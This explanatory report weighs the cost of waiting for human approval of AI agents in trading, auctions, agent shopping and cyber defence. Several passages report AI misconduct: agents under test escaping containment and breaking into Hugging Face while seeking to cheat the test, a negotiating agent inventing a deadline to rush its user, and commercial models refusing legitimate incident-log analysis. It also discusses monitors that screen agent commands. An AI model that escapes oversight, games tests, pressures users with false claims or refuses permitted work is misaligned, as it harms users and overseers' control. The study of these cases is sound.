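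They tested versions of the language model Qwen2.5 with 14 billion and 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Larger models generally decide better but respond more slowly. Storing the parameters with fewer bits makes a model faster but somewhat less accurate.

| Model and precision | Response time (milliseconds) | Return in one day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, 16-bit | 1,302 | 17.2% |
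| 14 billion, 8-bit | 801 | 23.1% |
| 14 billion, 8-bit with a fifth of layers at 4-bit | 713 | 26.5% |
| 14 billion, 8-bit with two-fifths of layers at 4-bit | 623 | 12.9% |
| 14 billion, all 4-bit | 489 | 0% |
| 7 billion, 16-bit | 619 | −3.3% |
| 7 billion, 8-bit | 394 | −12.9% |

Compressing the larger model helped at first, because the model responded faster and still made good decisions. Further compression halved the return and then eliminated it. The smaller model lost money even though it was faster than the best version of the larger one.

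Kang and colleagues found the same pattern in the fighting game *Street Fighter*, although the best model was smaller. A 3-billion-parameter model got the highest rating, ahead of slower 7-billion versions and a faster 1.5-billion one. Compressed to respond in 200 milliseconds, the 3-billion model won 80% of its matches against its uncompressed version, which took 349 milliseconds. Compressed further, to 178 milliseconds, it won only 12.5% because its decisions had become too poor. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so responding in less than 200 milliseconds would have brought no advantage even if the decisions had stayed as good.

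The trading returns shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because they come from two shares on one day, when stock markets around the world fell sharply, and from an invented rule for how prices worsen with delay. The returns also seem noisy. A more heavily compressed version of the 7-billion-parameter model lost 7.3%, while the 8-bit version lost 12.9% at almost the same speed. Despite the benchmark's name, its best agent took 713 milliseconds, about 15,000 times the median winning margin in London.

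In the simulation, a slower but better decision could earn more than a faster one. None of the agents consulted a human, though, and a reviewer who needed several minutes would have been too late, because the price gaps in the data closed quickly once other traders acted on them.

Research on language-model traders has grown quickly since then, but much of it is poorly suited to measuring the cost of delay. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed 185 studies published up to September 2026. In 80 of them, an agent chose trades and the researchers tested the results, usually in simulation. Only 47 of the 80 reported transaction costs, and only 47 explained how the agent's orders would be carried out. The second omission matters most here because if a simulation fills an order at the price the agent saw before it started thinking, it treats the agent's response time as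 zero. Such a test would also show no loss from a ten-minute pause. Xia and colleagues list latency among the field's main unsolved problems.

### Which trading decisions can wait?

The main distinction is between individual orders in a fast market and the strategy that produces them. The times in the first two rows below follow from the London data, and the others are rough estimates.

| Decision | How soon the answer goes out of date | Time for a reviewer? |
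|---|---|---|
| Take or cancel a stale quote | Microseconds | No |
| Post a new quote in a busy share | A minute or less | No |
| Begin a large purchase | Minutes to hours | Usually |
| Resume trading after a stop | Hours, if the firm can stay out | Yes |
| Raise a limit on losses or holdings | Hours to days | Yes |
| Adopt a new strategy | Days to weeks | Yes |

In the market-making example, a human can decide how far apart to set the two prices, how many shares the agent may hold, and which signals should make it cancel. Each choice governs thousands of orders, so even a day of deliberation adds almost nothing to the cost of each order. The agent then needs rules that let it place and cancel orders without asking.

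Even a single large order can sometimes wait for approval. Suppose a pension fund's agent wants to buy £10 million of shares spread across the FTSE 350, and a reviewer takes ten minutes to approve the purchase. At the index volatility in the London study, about 13% a year, a typical price change over ten minutes is 0.11%, or roughly £11,000. If the fund is buying only because it has new contributions to invest, that change is about as likely to help as to hurt, so the wait adds risk but costs close to nothing on average. If the agent is buying because of news that others can read too, the price will probably rise before the reviewer answers, and £11,000 becomes a more realistic estimate of the loss. The agent should also ask before it posts any part of the order, because the price of an order already in the book can become outdated during the wait.

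Stopping is different because the agent can act first and ask afterwards. If losses exceed a limit, it can cancel all its quotes at once and then ask a reviewer whether to resume. This holding action is usually cheap. In the example, the fast market maker gives up $15 per price jump while it is out of the market, and the slow one gives up nothing on average because it was breaking even.

Relying on a human to notice the problem is riskier. It can work when a fault continues for many minutes, as at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, but people have much less time when prices collapse and recover within minutes, as in the flash crash of 2010. Cancelling quotes also leaves the agent holding the shares it has already bought. If it holds $5 million in shares and the price falls by 1% a minute, a ten-minute wait costs nearly $500,000. Selling everything at once could push the price down further,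 so the firm has to decide beforehand how much the agent may sell while it waits.

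## How much does a pause cost in automated bidding?

On a stock exchange, the first firm to reach a stale quote gets it. An auction usually sells to the highest bidder, so an early bid has no advantage over one that arrives just before the close. An agent can therefore wait for a person's answer without losing anything, as long as it comes before bidding ends. How much an agent loses by pausing depends on how the auction closes and whether the person could have decided earlier.

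### Setting a maximum beforehand

Auction sites such as eBay offer *proxy bidding*. A bidder enters the most they are willing to pay, and the site's software bids for them, going only as high as needed to stay ahead. In an auction where bids rise in steps of $5, a bidder with a maximum of $120 leads at $85 if the next-highest maximum is $80. The bidder only has to decide how much the item is worth, and can do so days before the auction closes.

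Suppose an AI agent is bidding on a camera for a collector who would pay up to $200. She has authorised $120 and told the agent to ask before going higher. The auction closes at 8 p.m., and the price stands at $85. Five seconds before the close, a rival enters a maximum of $150 and takes the lead at $125. The agent asks the collector for permission to bid more. Four minutes later, she agrees to go up to $200, but the rival has already won the camera.

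If she had entered $200 at the start, the software would have beaten the rival at $155, leaving her $45 better off. The pause therefore cost her $45 and the seller $30. An auction that stays open for ten minutes after each late bid would have given her time to answer.

| Collector's arrangement | Fixed close | Ten-minute extension |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks, she answers in 4 minutes | Loses the camera | Wins at $155 |
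| Agent asks, she answers in 15 minutes | Loses the camera | Loses the camera |
| Maximum of $200 set beforehand | Wins at $155 | Wins at $155 |

A slow answer hurts her only if the rival's maximum lies between $120 and $200. She would still beat a rival whose maximum is $100, and she would not have matched one willing to pay $250. If the rival's maximum is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 to $220, and she never answers in time, the $120 limit costs her about $23 on average. A $180 limit would cost her about $1, because she would miss only cameras that would have cost her nearly $200. So a rough maximum set in advance is almost as good as an exact one.

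The agent also had the auction's closing time in advance, so it could have asked her at lunchtime for the most she would pay, instead of asking at 7:59:55 whether she would pay a little more.

A fixed maximum works less well when other people's bids contain information about an item's value. If a well-known dealer bids on an antique, the antique is more likely to be genuine, and the collector may reasonably want to raise her limit. She cannot do that if the dealer waits until the last few seconds to bid.

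### Fixed deadlines and automatic extensions

In 1999, eBay ended its auctions at a set time. Amazon ran similar auctions but extended them until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Roth and Ockenfels (2002), in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, compared 240 auctions from each site, half for computers and half for antiques, with 2,279 bidders in all. On eBay, 40% of the computer auctions and 59% of the antiques auctions received a bid in the last five minutes. On Amazon, the share was about 3% for both.

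Not all of these late bids won. The table counts the winning bids that arrived shortly before the deadline, which for Amazon is the deadline in force at the time of the bid.

| Winning bid arrived in the last | eBay, of 240 | Amazon, of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 17 | 0 |
| Minute | 66 | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 106 | 20 |
| Hour | 131 | 43 |

If an agent's owner took ten minutes to answer, the agent would have been too slow to respond to as many as 44% of the winning bids on eBay. If the owner took one minute, it would still have been too slow for up to 28%. On Amazon, an owner who answered in just under ten minutes would always have had time. These figures measure how often a pause could matter, not how much money it would have lost.

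Bidding in the last seconds, known as *sniping*, works well against people who raise their bids step by step, because they have no time to respond. It also lets experts hide what they know, which fits the higher rate of sniping in antiques auctions. More experienced bidders bid later on eBay and, if anything, earlier on Amazon, so procrastination is an unlikely explanation for sniping.

Sniping has risks. Roth and Ockenfels sent a survey to 368 late bidders on eBay, and a fifth replied. Most of those said they had at least once bid too late for the bid to get through, and had at least once been unable to be there at the end of an auction. The median estimate for each problem was 10% of attempts. Software reduces both risks. In September 2000, one service that placed bids seconds before the close failed to get 4.5% of them through. Its customers had chosen their maximum bids beforehand, so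 they had nothing to decide at the last second.

*An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions* (Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth, 2005) ruled out the possibility that the two sites had attracted different people. It randomly assigned 180 participants, in 30 groups of six, to different closing rules. Participants bid against each other in pairs for imaginary goods, which each bidder valued at between $6 and $10, and the winner received the difference between their value and the price in cash. One set of sessions used sealed bids. In the others, bidders could respond to each other until both stopped, and then had one last chance to bid. Under the Amazon rule, a successful last bid reopened the auction.

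At first, about 40% of participants bid late under every rule. By the 18th auction, about 10% bid late under the Amazon rule, 50% under a fixed close where one late bid in five got lost, and 80% under a fixed close where every late bid got through. This suggests that reliable bidding software makes sniping more attractive.

The Amazon rule raised slightly more money and sold slightly more often to the person who valued the item most. But in the second half of the experiment, the person with the higher value won 98% of fixed-close auctions when late bids always arrived, compared with 88% when late bids could get lost. By then, most participants had learned to bid close to their full value at the end, so they no longer needed time to respond. Ariely and colleagues warn against applying the revenue and efficiency results to real auction sites, which have more bidders and fewer lost bids.

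Language models also tend to bid late when an auction has a fixed close. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o bid in a simulated eBay-style market. It placed 63% of the deciding bids in the last scheduled period under a fixed close, but only 7% when late bids extended the auction. GPT-4o may have learned to bid late from online advice about sniping rather than by working out the strategy itself. Either way, an agent that waits to be outbid before asking its owner will probably face late bids from AI rivals too.

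### A tenth of a second to bid

When someone opens a web page, advertisers' software often bids for the space on it while the page loads. Google's *Real-time Bidding*, a guide for companies that connect to its advertising exchange, describes three steps:

1. Google sends each bidder a request describing the advertising slot.
2. The bidder's software chooses an advertisement and a price, and replies.
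3. The highest bid wins, and the page shows the winner's advertisement.

Google waits between 80 and 1,000 milliseconds for a bidder's reply, depending on the format and type of auction, and ignores replies that arrive later. This limit includes the time the messages spend travelling, so the bidding software has less time to decide. Google says the whole exchange takes around 100 milliseconds. A bidder gains no advantage by replying in 20 milliseconds instead of 70, as long as the reply arrives within the limit.

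An advertiser that bids late once loses only the chance to buy that slot, but one that is often late also loses future chances. Google's *Testing and Releasing Your Application* says bidders that want to receive requests from a given location can miss the deadline on at most 2% of requests. Elsewhere, Google asks for 85% of responses to arrive on time and says it throttles bidders that consistently fall short. An agent that stopped to ask a human about each slot would miss every auction and soon receive fewer requests.

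Having a person approve each advertisement would be impractical even without a deadline. A campaign that spends $2,000 a day at $5 per thousand advertisements buys 400,000 of them daily. At ten seconds each, approving one day's advertisements would take more than 1,100 hours. People instead set the budget, the highest price and the kinds of pages and viewers they want. Google lets buyers filter bid requests by such criteria before the requests reach their software.

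Decisions about the campaign itself can wait. Suppose the budget runs out at 3 p.m. and the agent asks for another $500. If the campaign spends $100 an hour and earns $1.30 for every dollar spent, an hour's wait costs $30 in lost profit, or less if the advertiser can buy equally good slots later. The pause would cost more during the last hour of a sale.

### AI agents that shop and negotiate

A buyer's agent can create a race by accepting the first offer it gets, even though ordinary shopping has no exchange enforcing a deadline in milliseconds. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated at Microsoft in which AI assistants ordered meals or hired contractors for customers, and other AI agents made offers on behalf of businesses. Across the models tested, assistants chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third.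 The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for responding first. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%.

In such a market, a restaurant whose agent asks the owner before quoting a price will usually lose the sale, even if the customer is in no hurry. Buyers could remove much of this disadvantage by having their agents collect offers for a minute before choosing. The experiment measured who got the deal, not whether prices rose. It also used models from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, treats a model's sensitivity to the order of offers as something to rule out before measuring its other preferences.

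Asking can also improve a deal. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 simulated negotiations with eight models. An agent either worked alone from a written description of its user's preferences or could consult a simulated user, who had to consent to the final deal. Being able to consult a user raised that side's payout by 13.7% on average. The gain was 7.0% when the user gave real answers only before the negotiation, and zero when the user sent only replies such as "I'll leave it to you". About half the benefit therefore came from a conversation that could take place before any rival was involved.

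The negotiations had a limited number of turns but no time limit, so the user's thinking time carried no penalty. The race formula from the purchasing example roughly shows how competing against a rival would change this. Suppose a deal is worth 107 if the agent has only an opening conversation with its user, 113.7 if it also consults the user during the negotiation, and nothing if a rival gets the deal first. If the rival takes 30 minutes on average, the later consultation is worthwhile only if the user's average reply time is under about two minutes.

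The gains averaged 36% in a game about the price of a single item but were not statistically significant in two games about dividing several kinds of goods. Claude Sonnet 5 gained only 1.7% across all games, which was also not statistically significant.

Some agents rushed their users for no reason. Pan and colleagues describe one that told its user it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. Such a claim could be harder to check in a real market, so users need to see the actual deadline, not just the agent's account of it.

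In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents acting for 69 of the company's employees agreed 186 sales of real goods, worth just over $4,000 in total, without asking anyone to approve them. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, which he could have prevented by looking at the offer. Stronger models got better prices. On average, the same item sold for $2.68 more when the larger of two models was selling and for $2.45 less when it was buying. The median price was $12. But agents could not win deals by acting faster, because the software gave them turns at random.

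None of these studies isolates the cost of waiting for human approval. To do that, researchers would need to keep the agents, goods and rivals the same and vary only how long the person takes to answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes a person who is available only some of the time, but its purchasing agent chooses among quotes it is given and does not compete with other buyers.

A buyer's agent may be able to avoid asking for a higher limit by approaching more sellers. *Parallelism or Concession?* (Xu and Zhu, 2026) models a buyer with time for only one round of negotiations, all under the same price cap. If each seller independently has a 50% chance of accepting the cap, one negotiation succeeds half the time and three succeed 87.5% of the time. But several sellers may accept at once, and with three negotiations the buyer has to get out of 0.6 surplus agreements on average.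 Xu and Zhu show that, under certain conditions, the best cap falls as the number of negotiations rises. They tested this only in simulations.

### Approving the payment

Payment rules also determine when a person has to be available. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out two ways to authorise a purchase.

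If the user is present, the shop signs a checkout listing the goods and price, and the agent passes it to a trusted screen that no language model controls. The user must approve that exact purchase before the agent can pay. AP2 leaves checkout details to other protocols, so it does not specify whether the shop reserves the item while the user decides. If the shop does, the user can take a few minutes without losing the item, but otherwise another buyer may take the last one.

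If the user will be absent, they approve constraints beforehand. The agent later signs a specific purchase itself, and the shop and the payment companies check that the purchase meets those constraints. AP2 recommends that this permission last only as long as the task requires.

Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol AP2*, documentation from a payments company that wants merchants to adopt the system, gives the example of a limited release of sneakers. The customer signs the conditions in advance, and the agent buys as soon as the shoes go on sale. This avoids the pause only if the conditions fit the offer. If the customer has approved up to $150 and the shoes cost $155, the agent has to ask the customer while other customers' agents are already paying.

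## How much does a pause cost in cyber defence?

A network's defenders don't know when an intruder will move next, and often don't know that there is one. This makes it harder for an agent to work out when it needs an answer than in an online auction, which has a published closing time.

Suppose the visitor who logged in to the accountant's account at 2:14 a.m. is a thief after the company's customer records. The company's security agent can try to block each stage of the theft, but every block would disrupt honest work if the alarm were false. Isolating a machine means cutting it off from the rest of the network.

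| What the thief does | What the agent could do | Harm if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Logs in with the accountant's password | Revoke the password and end the session | One person can't log in |
| Runs a program on the accountant's laptop | Isolate the laptop | One person can't work |
| Moves to a file server with an administrator's password | Revoke that password and isolate the server | A whole office loses its files |
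| Copies customer records and starts encrypting them | Take the order system down | The company stops trading |

Companies differ in which of these steps need approval. The later steps stop more people from working, so they tend to need approval from someone more senior, who may be harder to reach at night. A delay in approving a minor step can also force a decision about a more disruptive one. If the analyst takes half an hour to approve isolating the laptop, the thief may have reached the file server by then, and the company must choose between losing its records and cutting off the office.

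### How fast do intruders move?

*Breakout time* is the time from an intruder's first access to their first move onto another machine, here from the laptop to the file server. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported an average of 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025. According to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026), that was 65% faster than the year before, which implies an earlier average of about 48 minutes.

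Most of the other widely quoted figures come from Mandiant, an incident-response firm that Google owns. Its annual report, Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026*, measures the *hand-off*, in which the criminals who broke in pass their access to a second group that steals data or demands a ransom. It also covers *dwell time*, how long an intruder stays in a network before anyone detects it. Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026) relays Mandiant's estimate of how soon attackers exploit a software flaw.

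| Measure | 2025 | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout time, average | 29 minutes | About 48 minutes (2024) |
| Breakout time, fastest case | 27 seconds | |
| Start of data theft, one fast case | Within 4 minutes | |
| Hand-off to a second group, median | 22 seconds | Over 8 hours (2022) |
| Dwell time, median | 14 days | 11 days (2024) |
| First exploitation of a flaw, average | 7 days before the patch or disclosure | |

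The breakout average covers only financially motivated criminals, as IBTimes UK's *Cyberattack Breakout in Just 27 Seconds?* points out, so it leaves out spies, who may have good reason to move slowly. By definition, it also leaves out every intruder a defender stopped on the first machine. Slow intruders are easier to stop there, so the average probably makes intruders in general look faster than they are. Alarming speeds also help CrowdStrike sell its software, which blocks intruders automatically.

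The 22-second hand-off between groups of attackers doesn't measure how long a defender has before the damage starts. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so the hand-off can be complete before anyone in the second group has done anything. Hand-offs also appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant reasonably concludes that a minor infection that triggers an alert can quickly become a serious one.

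Dwell time, by contrast, rose in 2025, largely because of long-running espionage and North Koreans who take IT jobs under false identities. Mandiant's cases are probably worse than usual, since they involve companies that needed outside investigators. Still, an hour's wait for approval would lengthen a 14-day intrusion by only 0.3%. In such cases, nearly all the lost time passes before the defender detects the intrusion.

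The time defenders spend on approval alone is harder to establish. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* describes a long-standing industry target of one minute to detect an intrusion, 10 to investigate it and 60 to fix it. The target doesn't show how long defenders actually take, and it includes no separate time for approval.

### What does a ten-minute wait risk?

A ten-minute wait may be unsafe even when the average breakout time is 29 minutes. As in the race for the factory's machine, suppose the thief is equally likely to move in any minute. The table gives the chance that the thief reaches a second machine before the reviewer answers.

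| Reviewer's response time | 48-minute average breakout | 29-minute average breakout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2% | 3% |
| 10 minutes | 19% | 29% |
| 30 minutes | 46% | 64% |
| 60 minutes | 71% | 87% |

Whether a 29% risk is acceptable depends on what a false alarm would cost. Suppose one alarm in five is real, and isolating the first machine in time stops an intruder from spreading and doing $1 million of damage. Isolating an employee's laptop by mistake costs $500 in lost work, while mistakenly isolating the server that takes customers' orders costs $200,000. The reviewer is always right but takes ten minutes.

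Asking a human costs an average of $58,000 for either machine (0.2 × 0.29 × $1 million). Acting at once costs an average of $400 for the laptop (0.8 × $500) and $160,000 for the server (0.8 × $200,000). The agent should therefore isolate the laptop immediately and ask about the server.

With these numbers, asking a human about the server is worthwhile if the answer takes less than about 47 minutes. For the laptop, the limit is three and a half seconds. In 2024, when the average breakout time was 48 minutes, the limit for the server would have been 77 minutes. Faster intruders have shortened the limit, but it depends far more on whether the machine is a laptop or a server than on the change in breakout time from 2024 to 2025.

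### Was approval the bottleneck at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part in the attack, which began on 11 July. METR, which evaluates AI models, studied the agents and not the defenders, so accounts of the defence come from the two companies and from writers who have gone through their reports.

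The timeline below combines OpenAI's technical report with *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian IT firm noze. A cluster is a group of machines that run as one system.

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Staff investigate an alert and advise that the test need not stop | |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and shut it down | |
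| 7 July | Tests resume | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the same kind of service | |
| 11 July, 19:53 UTC | | Agents gain full control of a machine |
| 11 July, 22:43 UTC | | Agents gain administrator access to several clusters |
| 13 July | | Staff cut off access; the agents' last action is at 14:14 UTC |
| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to suspicious activity | |
| 20 July | Staff contain the agents and link them to the break-in | |

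Hugging Face's monitoring software detected the attack, and the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI-based system with connecting the signals that revealed it. But the software didn't mark the alert as critical or page the on-call team, according to Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* also reports that the alert didn't get the operators' attention, and that nobody followed up numerous attempts the company's defences had blocked over several days. In noze's account, the software never combined the signals while the attack was under way. All of these accounts place the delay before there was any decision for a person to approve.

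A human had time to respond. The agents needed 2 hours and 50 minutes to go from controlling one machine to administering several clusters. If the on-call engineer had received a request at 19:53 and taken ten minutes to approve it, 2 hours and 40 minutes would have remained. Instead, the agents stayed active for another 42 hours.

Removing the approval step might not have helped either. If Hugging Face had let its software isolate machines without approval only after a critical alert, the software would have done nothing, because it never rated the alert as critical. Approval to isolate one machine could also have been too narrow, because the agents spread to eleven machines and set up programs that restarted themselves. The engineer would have needed to approve a broader response or keep answering new requests.

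The break-in ran over a weekend, apparently because of when OpenAI happened to start its tests. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced an early alert to the hacking test and found that the agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move through the network. They advised that the test could continue. The problem was their judgement, so a faster answer would not have helped. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a quicker response. But stopping that test might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents later escaped through a different flaw.

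Restarting the tests may have done more harm than any slow approval. OpenAI resumed them two days after shutting down the compromised service, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood the significance of the agents' messages to each other. A day later, agents had found a new way to exchange messages. OpenAI would have lost some test results by waiting another week, but no rival was about to take anything from it in that time.

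AI models, rather than a person, caused one delay at Hugging Face by refusing a task. The company wanted to use commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and says it then did in hours what would usually take days. The time was saved on working out what had happened, which would have taken human reviewers much longer than approving an action.

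### The case against approval, and Hutchins's reply

Security companies often argue that defenders no longer have time to ask a human. Rapid7, which sells detection and response services, says that many procedures still assume a gap between the stages of an attack. If an intruder gets from a first login to the customer records in a few minutes, a reviewer who needs ten minutes will approve the right action too late. In the CrowdStrike case where data theft began within four minutes, almost any reviewer would have been too late.

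OpenAI expects criminals to adopt groups of attacking agents like the ones that escaped from its tests, and it wants defenders to use more AI. It sells such AI, but the escape is reasonable evidence that the threat is real.

Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry computer worm in 2017 and blogs as MalwareTech, rejects the argument in *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026). A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human help. Hutchins makes three main points:

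- Automated attacks outran people long before language models existed. In 2003, the number of computers infected by the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the worm reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes.
- Language models are one of the slowest forms of automation. WannaCry could have infected hundreds of computers in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello".
- Defenders do better by preventing attacks than by trying to react faster, and they don't need AI to do it.

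The Slammer comparison is correct, and no recent figure comes close to Slammer's rate of spread. At that rate, one infected computer becomes more than 100,000 in under two and a half minutes. This suggests that asking a human was already hopeless against some attacks in 2003. It also undermines the claim that AI created the problem, as does the 22-second hand-off, which came from criminals changing how they work together.

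The figures also support Hutchins's point that language models are slow. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. On the busiest day, they took one every 11 seconds. The agents needed up to 13 hours to go from running code on one part of the system to controlling several clusters, which is slower than some human criminals. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes another intrusion, which the security company Sysdig recorded in May 2026. In that case, an AI agent stole a database just under an hour after first getting access, which is fast but not unusual compared with an average breakout time of 29 minutes.

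Language models take over work that human intruders otherwise do, so their speed is better compared with a person's than with a worm's. The Slammer worm repeated a single trick, and a computer that was immune to it stayed immune. The agents at Hugging Face tried another route whenever one failed. Ordinary malware can't do that, so a human intruder has to stop and think about what to try next, and those stops give defenders much of their time. An agent that thinks for twenty seconds is slower than a worm but faster than a person, and it doesn't sleep. Hundreds of agents can also try different routes at once. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that agents increase the number of paths an attacker can test and the amount of evidence that defenders must interpret. The extra evidence takes a reviewer longer to read, even if the decision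 itself is no harder.

Hutchins also says that most criminals haven't adopted generative AI yet. He bases this on more than a decade of analysing criminals' own systems, which few people get to see. His claim could still become outdated quickly.

His case for prevention is the strongest of the three. About six months before the Slammer worm appeared, Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it used, so people who had installed the fix didn't need to react. At Hugging Face, a setup error had given one shared account administrator rights across several clusters, and a single stored file held 136 keys. The company could have corrected both on an ordinary working day. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026) similarly blames OpenAI for letting supposedly isolated agents share a component that had network access.

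Fast patching has limits, because attackers exploit some flaws before a patch exists. Mandiant's average of minus seven days suggests this is common, although a few flaws exploited secretly for months could pull the average down. Defenders can also separate machines from each other and limit what each password can open, which works even against unknown flaws. Hugging Face's priorities, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, include both measures, but also faster detection.

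Hutchins presents prevention as an alternative to reacting faster, and it can also allow more time for human approval. If better separation between machines doubled the average breakout time from 29 minutes to 58, the longest worthwhile wait for an answer about the order server would rise from 47 minutes to 93.

### When a quick response does the damage

CrowdStrike, the source of the breakout figures, also caused the best-known failure of a defensive change. On 19 July 2024, it sent a faulty update to the security software on its customers' Windows computers. The update contained new rules for recognising attacks, and CrowdStrike released such rules without a staged rollout to protect customers quickly. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand.

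If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of those computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The rest would have gone without the new rules for that hour. A human who only approved the release might not have prevented any crashes, since the fault was not obvious. The hour would have been useful because crashes on the first computers would have revealed the fault.

AI helps people find more software flaws, which has added to the pressure to change systems quickly. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes organisations racing to patch these flaws before hackers can use them, and sometimes causing new faults. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. The US director of national intelligence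 attributed the security agency's outage to urgent patching.

The link to patching is weaker for the other outages. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Microsoft partly blamed a failure during a server upgrade, and that the government said there was no sign the outages were connected. This evidence doesn't fully support Political Wire's headline, *How AI Is Driving Mass Tech Outages* (2026). Rushed patching is still a real risk. In DiMolfetta's *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (2026), former security officials say that pressure to fix flaws quickly can make downtime more likely if staff aren't careful.

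A company can decide whether to delay a patch in the same way it decides whether to isolate a server. Suppose a patch has a 1% chance of causing a $500,000 outage, and a day of testing would catch four out of five such faults. Testing would then save $4,000 on average (0.01 × 0.8 × $500,000). If a break-in would cost $1 million, the day's delay is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in during that day is below 0.4%.

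For an internal server that few people can reach, the chance may well be lower than that, so the company should test the patch first. If the server is open to the internet and attackers are already using the flaw, the company should probably patch at once. If its customers can manage without the service for a day, it may instead be able to block outside access to the server while it tests.

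## How much does human review add?

The calculations for the factory's machine and the order server assumed a reviewer who is always or almost always right. Suppose the engineer spots only 13.6% of the machines that don't fit and approves all the others. Even with no rival, asking her is then worth only about $74,000 on average, compared with $70,000 for buying at once. Against a rival that takes 30 minutes on average to act, the longest worthwhile wait falls from about 13 minutes to less than two.

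The 13.6% comes from a test of more than a thousand people who were reviewing a coding agent's commands.

### What 1,053 testers missed

By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code used to ask its user before acting. In August 2026, Anthropic began moving many customers to *auto mode*, in which a separate program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the evidence for this change.

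A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester answered. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published counts also show how far the two overlapped:

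| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding human review after auto mode's automated check would have raised the number of commands caught from 937 to 943. The testers refused only about 5% of the commands that auto mode let through, so they were least effective on the commands it missed.

Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous and does $20,000 of damage. At these rates, a human reviewer working alone saves an average of $2.72 per request. If auto mode has already screened the command, the reviewer saves only 11 cents, less than the 28 cents that ten seconds of a developer's time costs at $100 an hour. If the damage would be $1 million, review after screening saves $5.70, which is more than it costs. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

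The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who got through 50 requests may also have clicked fastest.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that stop less often. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A developer responsible for her employer's database might read more carefully. The comparison also leaves out how often auto mode blocks harmless commands, which matters because a check that blocked every command would score 100%.

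Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't make them safe. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's broader security claims. As a hard case, he describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running a test, using a program that also steals data. A human who saw that request would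 probably approve it too.

### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. Neither figure measures how accurately users judge safety. Most commands are safe, so approving nearly all of them may be correct, and a user can reject a safe plan because she prefers another approach. Still, the gap suggests that people read plans more carefully than commands.

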